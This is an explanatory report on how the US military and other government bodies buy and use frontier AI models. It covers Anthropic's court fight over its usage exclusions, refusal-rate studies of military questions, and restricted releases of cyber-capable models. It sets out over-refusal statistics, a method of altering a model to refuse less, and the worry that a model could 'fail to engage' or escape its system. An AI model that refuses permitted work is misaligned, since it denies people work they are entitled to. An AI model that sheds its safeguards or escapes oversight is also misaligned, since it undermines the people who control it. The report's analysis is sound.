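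The public knows much less about what the models do on classified networks. The most serious claim comes from The Wall Street Journal, which, according to The Intercept, reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign during the war with Iran, including for "target identification". That could mean that the model summarised intelligence reports about a building analysts had already selected, or that it searched the data and proposed the building. In the second case, a mistake could put a place on the target list that no human had considered. In July, Warren was still asking the Pentagon whether it used AI at any stage of target selection and how it checked the results.

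Officials have given more detail about less sensitive work. Hetrick said that an AI agent his team developed with the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool, for the White House's World Cup task force, cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. His team builds tools on several platforms, including GenAI.mil and Maven, but MeriTalk does not report which platform or model these two used. The numbers come from the person in charge of the project. They exclude the time people spent checking the output and don't measure how often it was wrong.

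Developers may not know much more than outsiders about how the military uses their models. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know.

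## Who decides what the military may do with a model?

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so it relied on a contract to rule out certain uses. By March 2026 the Pentagon had rejected two of these exclusions and declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. Two courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite results on that declaration. Much of the detail below comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

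### Anthropic's two exclusions

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It also permitted weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision.

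Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing this policy. Monitoring software on Claude Gov scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the software couldn't block anything. If an officer had asked Claude to search the phone records of an entire American city and Claude had not refused, Anthropic would have known only if someone else told the company.

The company excluded autonomous warfare because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, and a mistake could be grave. It also excluded surveillance, arguing that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address" and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

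### From negotiation to a ban

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which would let the department use Claude for anything the law permits, even if Anthropic's own policy prohibited it. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

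On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier. In his AI strategy memorandum, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's contracts for AI services. He placed the order under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft terms from December to early March. Amodei wrote on 15 January that he based his proposals on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the department conducts operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

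Two episodes made defence officials doubt that they could depend on the company. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. In the other episode, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The government's record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the department before the break that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

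Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

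Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon from selling cloud services to both the Pentagon and Anthropic.

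The formal decision came after the announcements. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March setting out the risk, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

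### The two supply-chain laws

Hegseth used two statutes, and their wording largely explains why the courts reached different results. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry left the military open to attack. The section covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Such systems include those used for intelligence or to command forces, and those built into weapons. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress.

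The newer statute, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers a risk from "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate" to the list of things that person might do to a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). A company that objects must petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in California.

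The government soon retreated from Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. In the California case, its lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Under the section 3252 designation, contractors could even use Claude to write software that would go into a national-security system, though the department might forbid that by other means.

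### What the California court decided

Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. She held that the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have let the company respond before penalising it. She also found the designation unlawful because Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk and the department had skipped required steps. She rejected a claim that the president had breached the separation of powers.

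Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has a copy, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and then argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

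Lin found this hard to believe, given how the government had behaved. Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation, and by April officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model.

She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and she said it was free to choose its suppliers. She also did not decide whether the two exclusions were good policy. In effect, the government could refuse Anthropic's terms but could not punish the company across the economy for arguing about them in public.

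### What the appeals court decided

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

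The case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts such as planting malicious code. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating how it works, whatever the motive. He accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState.

Katsas also found good reason for the department's worry. Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing things government users asked for, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left officials unsure what it would do next. He wrote that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

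This and Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its policy by technical means can both be true. Anthropic cannot change the copy the Pentagon is running, but it can train a new refusal into the next version before delivering it. The Pentagon's tests might catch such a refusal, but no set of tests covers every situation a model could face in a war.

The evidence that refusals had already caused trouble is weaker. In California the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

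The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin concluded that he was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that Hegseth excluded the company because it refused a contract term the department considered essential. Michael's memo gives some support to both readings. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, rose again when it claimed a role in approving operations, and became worse when the company grew "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned a military use of its model. Most of these complaints concern control over the model, which supports the majority's reading. But the complaint about the press supports Lin's, because it is hard to see why hostility there would make software more dangerous. Hegseth's public attack on the company's "arrogance" also supports Lin's reading.

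The majority did not hold that Anthropic was an enemy or a saboteur, or rule on which weapons or kinds of surveillance are lawful. It also left Lin's judgment against the wider orders in place, because it was interpreting a different statute.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the 2018 law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage and didn't have in mind an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

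On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same panel or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also objects that the majority excused the department's procedural failings by reasoning that a proper process would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to other threats.

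The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive, which is a small sample. The designation remains in force while the request is pending.

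### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's amendment for classified networks dates from 27 February, the day the government broke with Anthropic. The company published an account of the terms the next day. On 8 July, it listed three uses that its defence contracts exclude: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the list.

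Two of the three closely resemble Anthropic's exclusions, so the Pentagon seems to have accepted from one company roughly what it refused from another. The exact clauses may explain this. If a contract forbids a use outright, the ban lasts until both sides agree to change it. If it forbids the use only where law or department policy already does, the Pentagon can loosen the ban by rewriting its policy. The summary of 8 July does not distinguish between these two kinds of ban. In her July letter, Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms had changed between 28 February and 1 May, and whether he had offered any other company language that he did not offer Anthropic.

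**Technical safeguards** are another possible difference. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day he lost the customer, so the memo is weak evidence of how well the layer works. In principle, a classifier that blocks forbidden requests gives stronger protection than a contract clause the supplier can't monitor. But the government redacted the oversight section of OpenAI's amendment, so outsiders can't check what OpenAI may block.

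The D.C. Circuit's reasoning makes such safeguards a legal risk for suppliers. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, a supplier that enforces its limits in software gives the government better grounds for a designation than one that only puts them in writing. OpenAI could face the same argument in a dispute with the Pentagon.

**Existing law** is a third kind of limit. The eight agreements of May 2026 allow "lawful operational use". If a company's contract has no further exclusions, only the law and the department's own policies limit what the military may do with its model.

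### What the law already requires

Warren, citing the Congressional Research Service, notes that no American law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from January 2023. It requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

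The directive does not ban weapons that fire without a human decision. If a ship's defences must stop a missile that will arrive in seconds, a commander might use judgment by deciding when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at, then let it fire by itself. Whether that is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Warren asked Hegseth how the department decides, and whether he planned to change the directive. The Pentagon can revise it without a vote in Congress because it is a department policy, not a statute.

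Surveillance law has a different gap. The Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets that include personal information about Americans. An agency could, for example, buy a year of location records from a broker that collected them through phone apps. A few analysts could follow some of the people in the records, but a model could search the whole set and list everyone who visited a particular mosque and later attended a protest. The agency might have bought every record lawfully, yet many people would call the result mass surveillance.

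An all-lawful-uses clause would prevent this only if the law prohibited it. Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance might also prevent it, but the company would need to define the term precisely enough for an analyst to know when a search violated the exclusion.

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's argument begins with accountability. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws and controls the money, and officers who break those laws can be punished, but nobody elected Amodei. If he can forbid two uses now, he or another executive can forbid a third later, perhaps during a war. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, but it can still object to needing a supplier's permission.

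There is also a practical argument, which doesn't depend on who has the better values. Commanders have to know in advance what their equipment will do. Terms such as "mass surveillance" are open to dispute, and commanders should not have to ask a company what it meant in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical systems staying in the contract while keeping control over lawful uses. By Michael's own account, the Pentagon had made this problem worse by relying on a single model.

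Anthropic can reply that it never claimed a right to direct the military. It offered a product on stated terms, and the Pentagon accepted similar terms for two years. When the Pentagon no longer liked the terms, Anthropic offered to help it leave. A manufacturer that knows its brakes fail above a certain speed should be able to say so in the contract. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely of this kind, because it thought Claude would make deadly mistakes.

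Anthropic's objection to surveillance was more political, since Claude might be very good at it. The company pointed to gaps in the law. Elected officials set the legal limits before a machine could read all the data an agency had bought, and they may take years to update them. A supplier that waits for them could help build a surveillance system that is hard to dismantle.

These arguments conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Pentagon has good reason to want a supplier whose model will do whatever the law allows, and it can buy from one. That doesn't make a company with narrower terms a security threat, especially when the department can test the company's model and replace it. But Anthropic's exclusions could never have settled what the military does with AI, because they covered only one supplier's product, and that supplier could not see how it was used. Only Congress can set a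 limit that applies to every model. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and that companies should help inform these decisions, "not make them alone".

### Claude leaves the Pentagon and stays in civilian offices

The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude ended at the start of September. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the last tenth or so of the classified work was on track to move by the end of the month, according to Vincent. The department therefore missed its own deadline, at least for classified systems, though its leaders had called the matter urgent.

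Many civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had dropped Claude within days of Trump's order. But on 27 October Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, announced a new agreement. Business Today reports that it gives federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies a 40 per cent discount on Claude, with no minimum spending. The agreement covers sensitive but unclassified work and replaces an offer of $1 per user that was due to expire on 31 October.

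Anthropic says that about 500 American government organisations use Claude and that weekly users of its government service have increased roughly eightfold since February. Nobody has independently verified these figures, and the growth rate means little without the starting number of users.

The agreement did not lift the Pentagon's designation, so a defence contractor still may not use Claude in its work for the Pentagon, even though a tax office can buy it at a discount.

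## Are government versions more capable or only less restricted?

A tax office can buy Claude at a discount, but Anthropic reserves Claude Gov for national-security agencies working on classified networks. OpenAI, Google and xAI also sell government versions, meaning models or services available only to public bodies. We can't tell from the label alone whether a developer has trained a government version to do something new or is running the commercial model on separate computers.

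### Claude Gov

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025. It said the models refuse less than its ordinary models when handling classified information, better understand intelligence and defence documents, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better for intelligence analysts. The company said it had built them using feedback from agencies and given them the same safety testing as its other models. A person familiar with the product said the models could work in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*.

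The first claim concerns safeguards. Caution about documents stamped "secret" makes some sense in a commercial model, because a member of the public who pastes one in may well have a leaked copy. An analyst with a security clearance reads such documents all day, so each refusal is a false alarm. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its California lawsuit, adds military operations and threat analysis to the subjects on which Claude Gov is "less prone to refuse".

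The other three claims concern what the model can do. The announcement left open whether these improvements came from training, which would change the model itself, or just from better instructions, which can also improve a model's handling of intelligence reports to some extent. The complaint, however, mentions "a custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, so these agencies have had a model with different weights from any available to the public. Anthropic's chief executive claimed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company was the first frontier developer to supply custom models to national-security customers.

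Different weights don't necessarily make a model more capable, because Anthropic could have used the extra training mostly to reduce refusals. To test the claim about languages, someone would have to have Claude Gov and the commercial model it came from translate the same passages from, say, Dari, and ask fluent speakers to grade the translations without knowing which model produced them. Nobody seems to have published a test like this for any of the four claims. Anthropic's announcement included no results and did not name the commercial model. Outside researchers can't run the test because only people who work in classified environments can use Claude Gov.

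Officials' praise for Claude also doesn't show whether its government version is more capable than the commercial one. The complaint cites press reports in which senior officials said that competing models "are just behind" in specialised government work, and one official complained of Anthropic that "they are that good". These officials were comparing Claude with other companies' models, and they would have had the same impression if commercial Claude were better than its commercial rivals. They also had little to compare it with on the classified networks, where Claude was reportedly the only frontier model at the time.

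Claude Gov still had restrictions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that it was not a "helpful only" model, the industry's term for a model that its developer has not trained to refuse requests. He also wrote that it had classifiers that could block requests, but Judge Lin found that the monitoring software couldn't block anything. The judge's finding is more reliable because both sides had the chance to contest the evidence for it. Anthropic told the court that it had never trained or tested Claude for autonomous warfare, so a version with no refusals might have attempted that work and done it badly.

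### ChatGPT Gov and ChatGPT Mil

OpenAI claimed much less for its first government version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), an agency could install the service in its own part of Microsoft's cloud. The service ran GPT-4o, which OpenAI then called its flagship model, and had "many of the same features" as the version it sold to companies. The ordinary usage policies applied. The agency gained more control over its data and, OpenAI hoped, faster security approval. The main difference was that its staff could then give the model sensitive documents that they couldn't put into the public service.

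ChatGPT Mil, the version on GenAI.mil, is harder to classify. In February 2026 OpenAI promised "a custom version of ChatGPT", which might suggest retraining, and Breaking Defense traced it to the company's programme for adapting its models to federal users. A defence official told Tucker that engineers had built ChatGPT Mil in "a separate sort of environment" because the department's sensitive information could not go on a commercial model. That describes a separate copy on separate computers, which could have the same weights as the commercial version, and the Pentagon advertised "a familiar commercial experience".

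OpenAI also said that ChatGPT Mil would have safeguards in the model and the platform while "supporting all lawful uses". If it answers lawful military questions that the ordinary ChatGPT refuses, OpenAI must have changed the safeguards as well as the rules of use. The company hasn't published a comparison of the two versions. The change would hardly matter for the work that officials described to Tucker, because the public version is unlikely to refuse to draft a transport request or reconcile two sets of maintenance records. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they didn't want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat.

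### Gemini for Government and Grok for Government

Lopez, on an official Air Force website, calls the first tool on GenAI.mil the department's "special version of Gemini". Tucker's account suggests that the difference is mainly added security functions. The defence official he interviewed preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text, and a user of the two commercial products might make the same comparison.

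xAI promised more. When it announced Grok for Government in July 2025, most of the offer consisted of Grok 4 and tools that xAI itself described as commercial products, but it also promised "unique capabilities", including custom models for national security. It would build custom models for "critical science" too and make them available in classified settings, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The products xAI is known to have supplied since then are closer to its commercial range. In September 2025 GSA, the federal government's central buying agency, announced that agencies could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per organisation, with help from xAI's engineers (GSA, 2025). The version on GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon attributes to a supplier called Starshield AI, offers several reasoning modes, customisable workspaces and reusable "playbooks" for common tasks, all of which help people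 organise their work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. xAI may have delivered a custom model on a classified network, but the features listed for GenAI.mil don't include one.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The best evidence that the Pentagon has asked for a less restricted model is P00003, a document it may have released by mistake among the contract papers from The Intercept's lawsuit. The document expands OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI would deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines Mission Models as OpenAI models that are designed for national-security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". It does not specify the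 problem sets or which kinds of request the models should stop refusing.

A separate paper, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day, but OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had removed it before the two sides signed.

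The Intercept had reasons to doubt this. Its request had excluded drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as one. When asked, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

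Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the document might be a draft but said he was unsure exactly what it was. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Days after the first confirmation, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

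Bliss's statement is narrower than Evans's. It would be true even if OpenAI had accepted the phrase on 6 February and the two sides had dropped it from the amendment of 27 February. Evans ruled that out by saying that OpenAI had "never agreed" to such a requirement. The paper of 6 February can't settle the question, because it shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003 but not which text. The lawyer's first answer supports The Intercept, though the lawyer may only have been repeating what the Pentagon's records office believed. The final P00003 would resolve the dispute. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article.)

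OpenAI says the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse. The amendment of 27 February kept the heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text beneath it. OpenAI probably still had some work to do on special models, but outsiders can't see how the contract now defines them. Evans denied a contractual requirement, but OpenAI could still supply models that refuse less without promising a particular rate.

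Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". The phrase doesn't quite imply that, since a model that rarely refuses could still have classifiers around it and strict rules of use. By OpenAI's account, its agreement for classified networks prohibits deliberately tracking Americans, even with personal data the government has bought. But a model trained to refuse very little might carry out a forbidden search anyway, so compliance would depend on the user and whoever checks the logs.

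### How much fewer refusals are worth

An invented example shows why a buyer might care so much about refusals. Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a model 100 tasks, and the model succeeds in 70 per cent of those it attempts. If it refuses 40 per cent of the tasks, it attempts 60 and completes 42. If the developer reduces refusals to 3 per cent, it attempts 97 and completes about 68. The analyst gets about 26 more finished tasks, although the model is no more skilled.

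If a model refuses a share *r* of requests and succeeds in a share *s* of the rest, the user's success rate is (1 − *r*) × *s*. A model that refuses 40 per cent of requests can therefore complete at most 60 tasks in 100, even if it succeeds at every task it accepts, so the analyst would do better with the mediocre model that refuses 3 per cent.

Removing refusals barely helps people whose requests are rarely refused. If a model refuses 1 per cent of a payroll clerk's requests, removing every refusal would let the clerk finish less than one extra task in 100, and a more capable model would help far more.

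The formula also assumes that the refused tasks are no harder than the others, which may be wrong. A model that refuses questions about an obscure weapon might answer them poorly even without the restriction. If the model succeeds at only half of the 37 tasks it newly attempts, the analyst's total rises to between 60 and 61 instead of 68.

### How often models refuse military questions

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured refusal rates in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. They tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces. The table gives some of their results as percentages of replies. An "evasion" is a reply that neither refuses nor answers the question, for example by staying very general.

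| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The researchers attributed the blank replies to guardrails outside the model, which probably means classifiers. They expected that a developer could remove these fairly easily for a military customer. Refusals that come from training are harder to change.

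These rates are much higher than a soldier would meet in ordinary work, because the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse. The test recorded whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and argue that such models should never refuse. They keep the veterans' questions private, though US military staff and civil servants may ask to audit them.

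The difference between capability and restriction is clearest in the results for the company's own models. The company made EdgeRunner 20B by further training a small open model from OpenAI for military tasks. EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7 per cent of the questions and OpenAI's original refused 97.0 per cent, so the military training barely affected refusals. The researchers then altered EdgeRunner 20B to refuse less. The share of questions it answered rose from 3.0 to 69.5 per cent, while its scores on other military tasks fell by about 2 per cent on average. A customer would have found the altered model far more useful for these questions, although it was slightly less capable. The same may not hold for a much larger model such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic says it made both more capable and less likely to refuse.

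Refusal rates are very different for other military questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions drawn from military doctrine and found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost none of them. ChatGPT Gov launched with GPT-4o, so an officer with questions about doctrine would have gained very little from a less restricted version. The smaller models Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B did refuse questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1 refused questions in nine categories, although it had refused less often than any other model in the EdgeRunner test.

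A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the questions it is asked. A Pentagon requirement for "minimal" refusals means little unless it specifies the questions, and the version of P00003 that The Intercept obtained did not specify them.

### Where government systems lag behind

Government users often have older models than the public. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, Nextgov/FCW listed two models as already available to government customers, the same two that Anthropic had offered to intelligence agencies a year earlier. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reported that GPT-5.4 became available to federal users on two of Amazon's cloud services in June 2026. Defense One (2026) described it as OpenAI's latest model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public in April. Some agencies may have had a newer model by another route, so this shows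 a lag on Amazon's services but not necessarily across the government.

ChatGPT Mil also opened late: in June an OpenAI official was still predicting a launch in early July, but it opened almost two months after that. Neither Tucker nor MeriTalk identifies the model it runs, so outsiders can't tell how old the model was when staff received it.

A former defence official who worked on the security tests told Tucker that preparing a frontier model for GenAI.mil was "arduous". Besides finding computers and data for the model, the department has to keep track of each user's security conditions and anticipate what people will ask. As DISA builds the system, the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could break into the system or the model could get out. These checks are reasonable for a service open to three million people, but while the department carries them out, the public gets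 newer models.

Government versions may also lack functions that commercial versions normally include. ChatGPT Mil launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task). The Pentagon said it would add other features "over time" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

When the official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, the complaint was about missing functions of this kind, not refusals, so a less restricted model would not have helped. The official thought the department had "a vision to get there" but should not oversell its progress.

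The Pentagon has also denied its staff a model that the public can buy. Because of its dispute with Anthropic, this official could pay for Claude at home but not use it on GenAI.mil. The dispute also makes it harder to interpret Emil Michael's remark that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. If the Pentagon stopped updating Claude when it broke with the company in February, those users were comparing a recent model with one months out of date.

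Conditions in the field also limit what government users can do. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power to be a good fit for combat, according to Tucker, and the Pentagon is testing other tools for that purpose. A soldier with a poor connection may be able to do less with ChatGPT than a civilian with a phone. An analyst at headquarters might accept a model that is six months old if it can read last night's intercepted messages.

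## How do restricted releases to vetted customers work?

Government customers often get a model later than the public does. In a restricted release, the developer checks who a customer is and what it does, then supplies a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, that others can't get. The best publicly documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a series of models exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

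### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker into a system) and writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. A good programming assistant needs the same skill, so these abilities are hard to leave out of one.

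Within a few weeks, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that will let people check later what the company knew in April.

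Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block Mythos Preview's most dangerous output, and planned to try new ones on a weaker model first. Meanwhile, it gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. Partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before attackers had a comparable model.

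Carvão (2026, *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*) called this a departure from how developers had previously released closed models. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, and many suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic chose partners based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other developers to have models of this class within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards.

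### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave selected organisations Mythos 5, the same model with some of the cybersecurity and biology safeguards lifted. The US government suspended access to both that month. Anthropic has since continued to release models in these pairs, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

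The timing of the first pair is odd, because Anthropic had written on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone. The difficulty was making the safeguards both strong and precise. Anthropic appears to have settled for strong but imprecise safeguards in Fable 5. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that the model might refuse some legitimate security work (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

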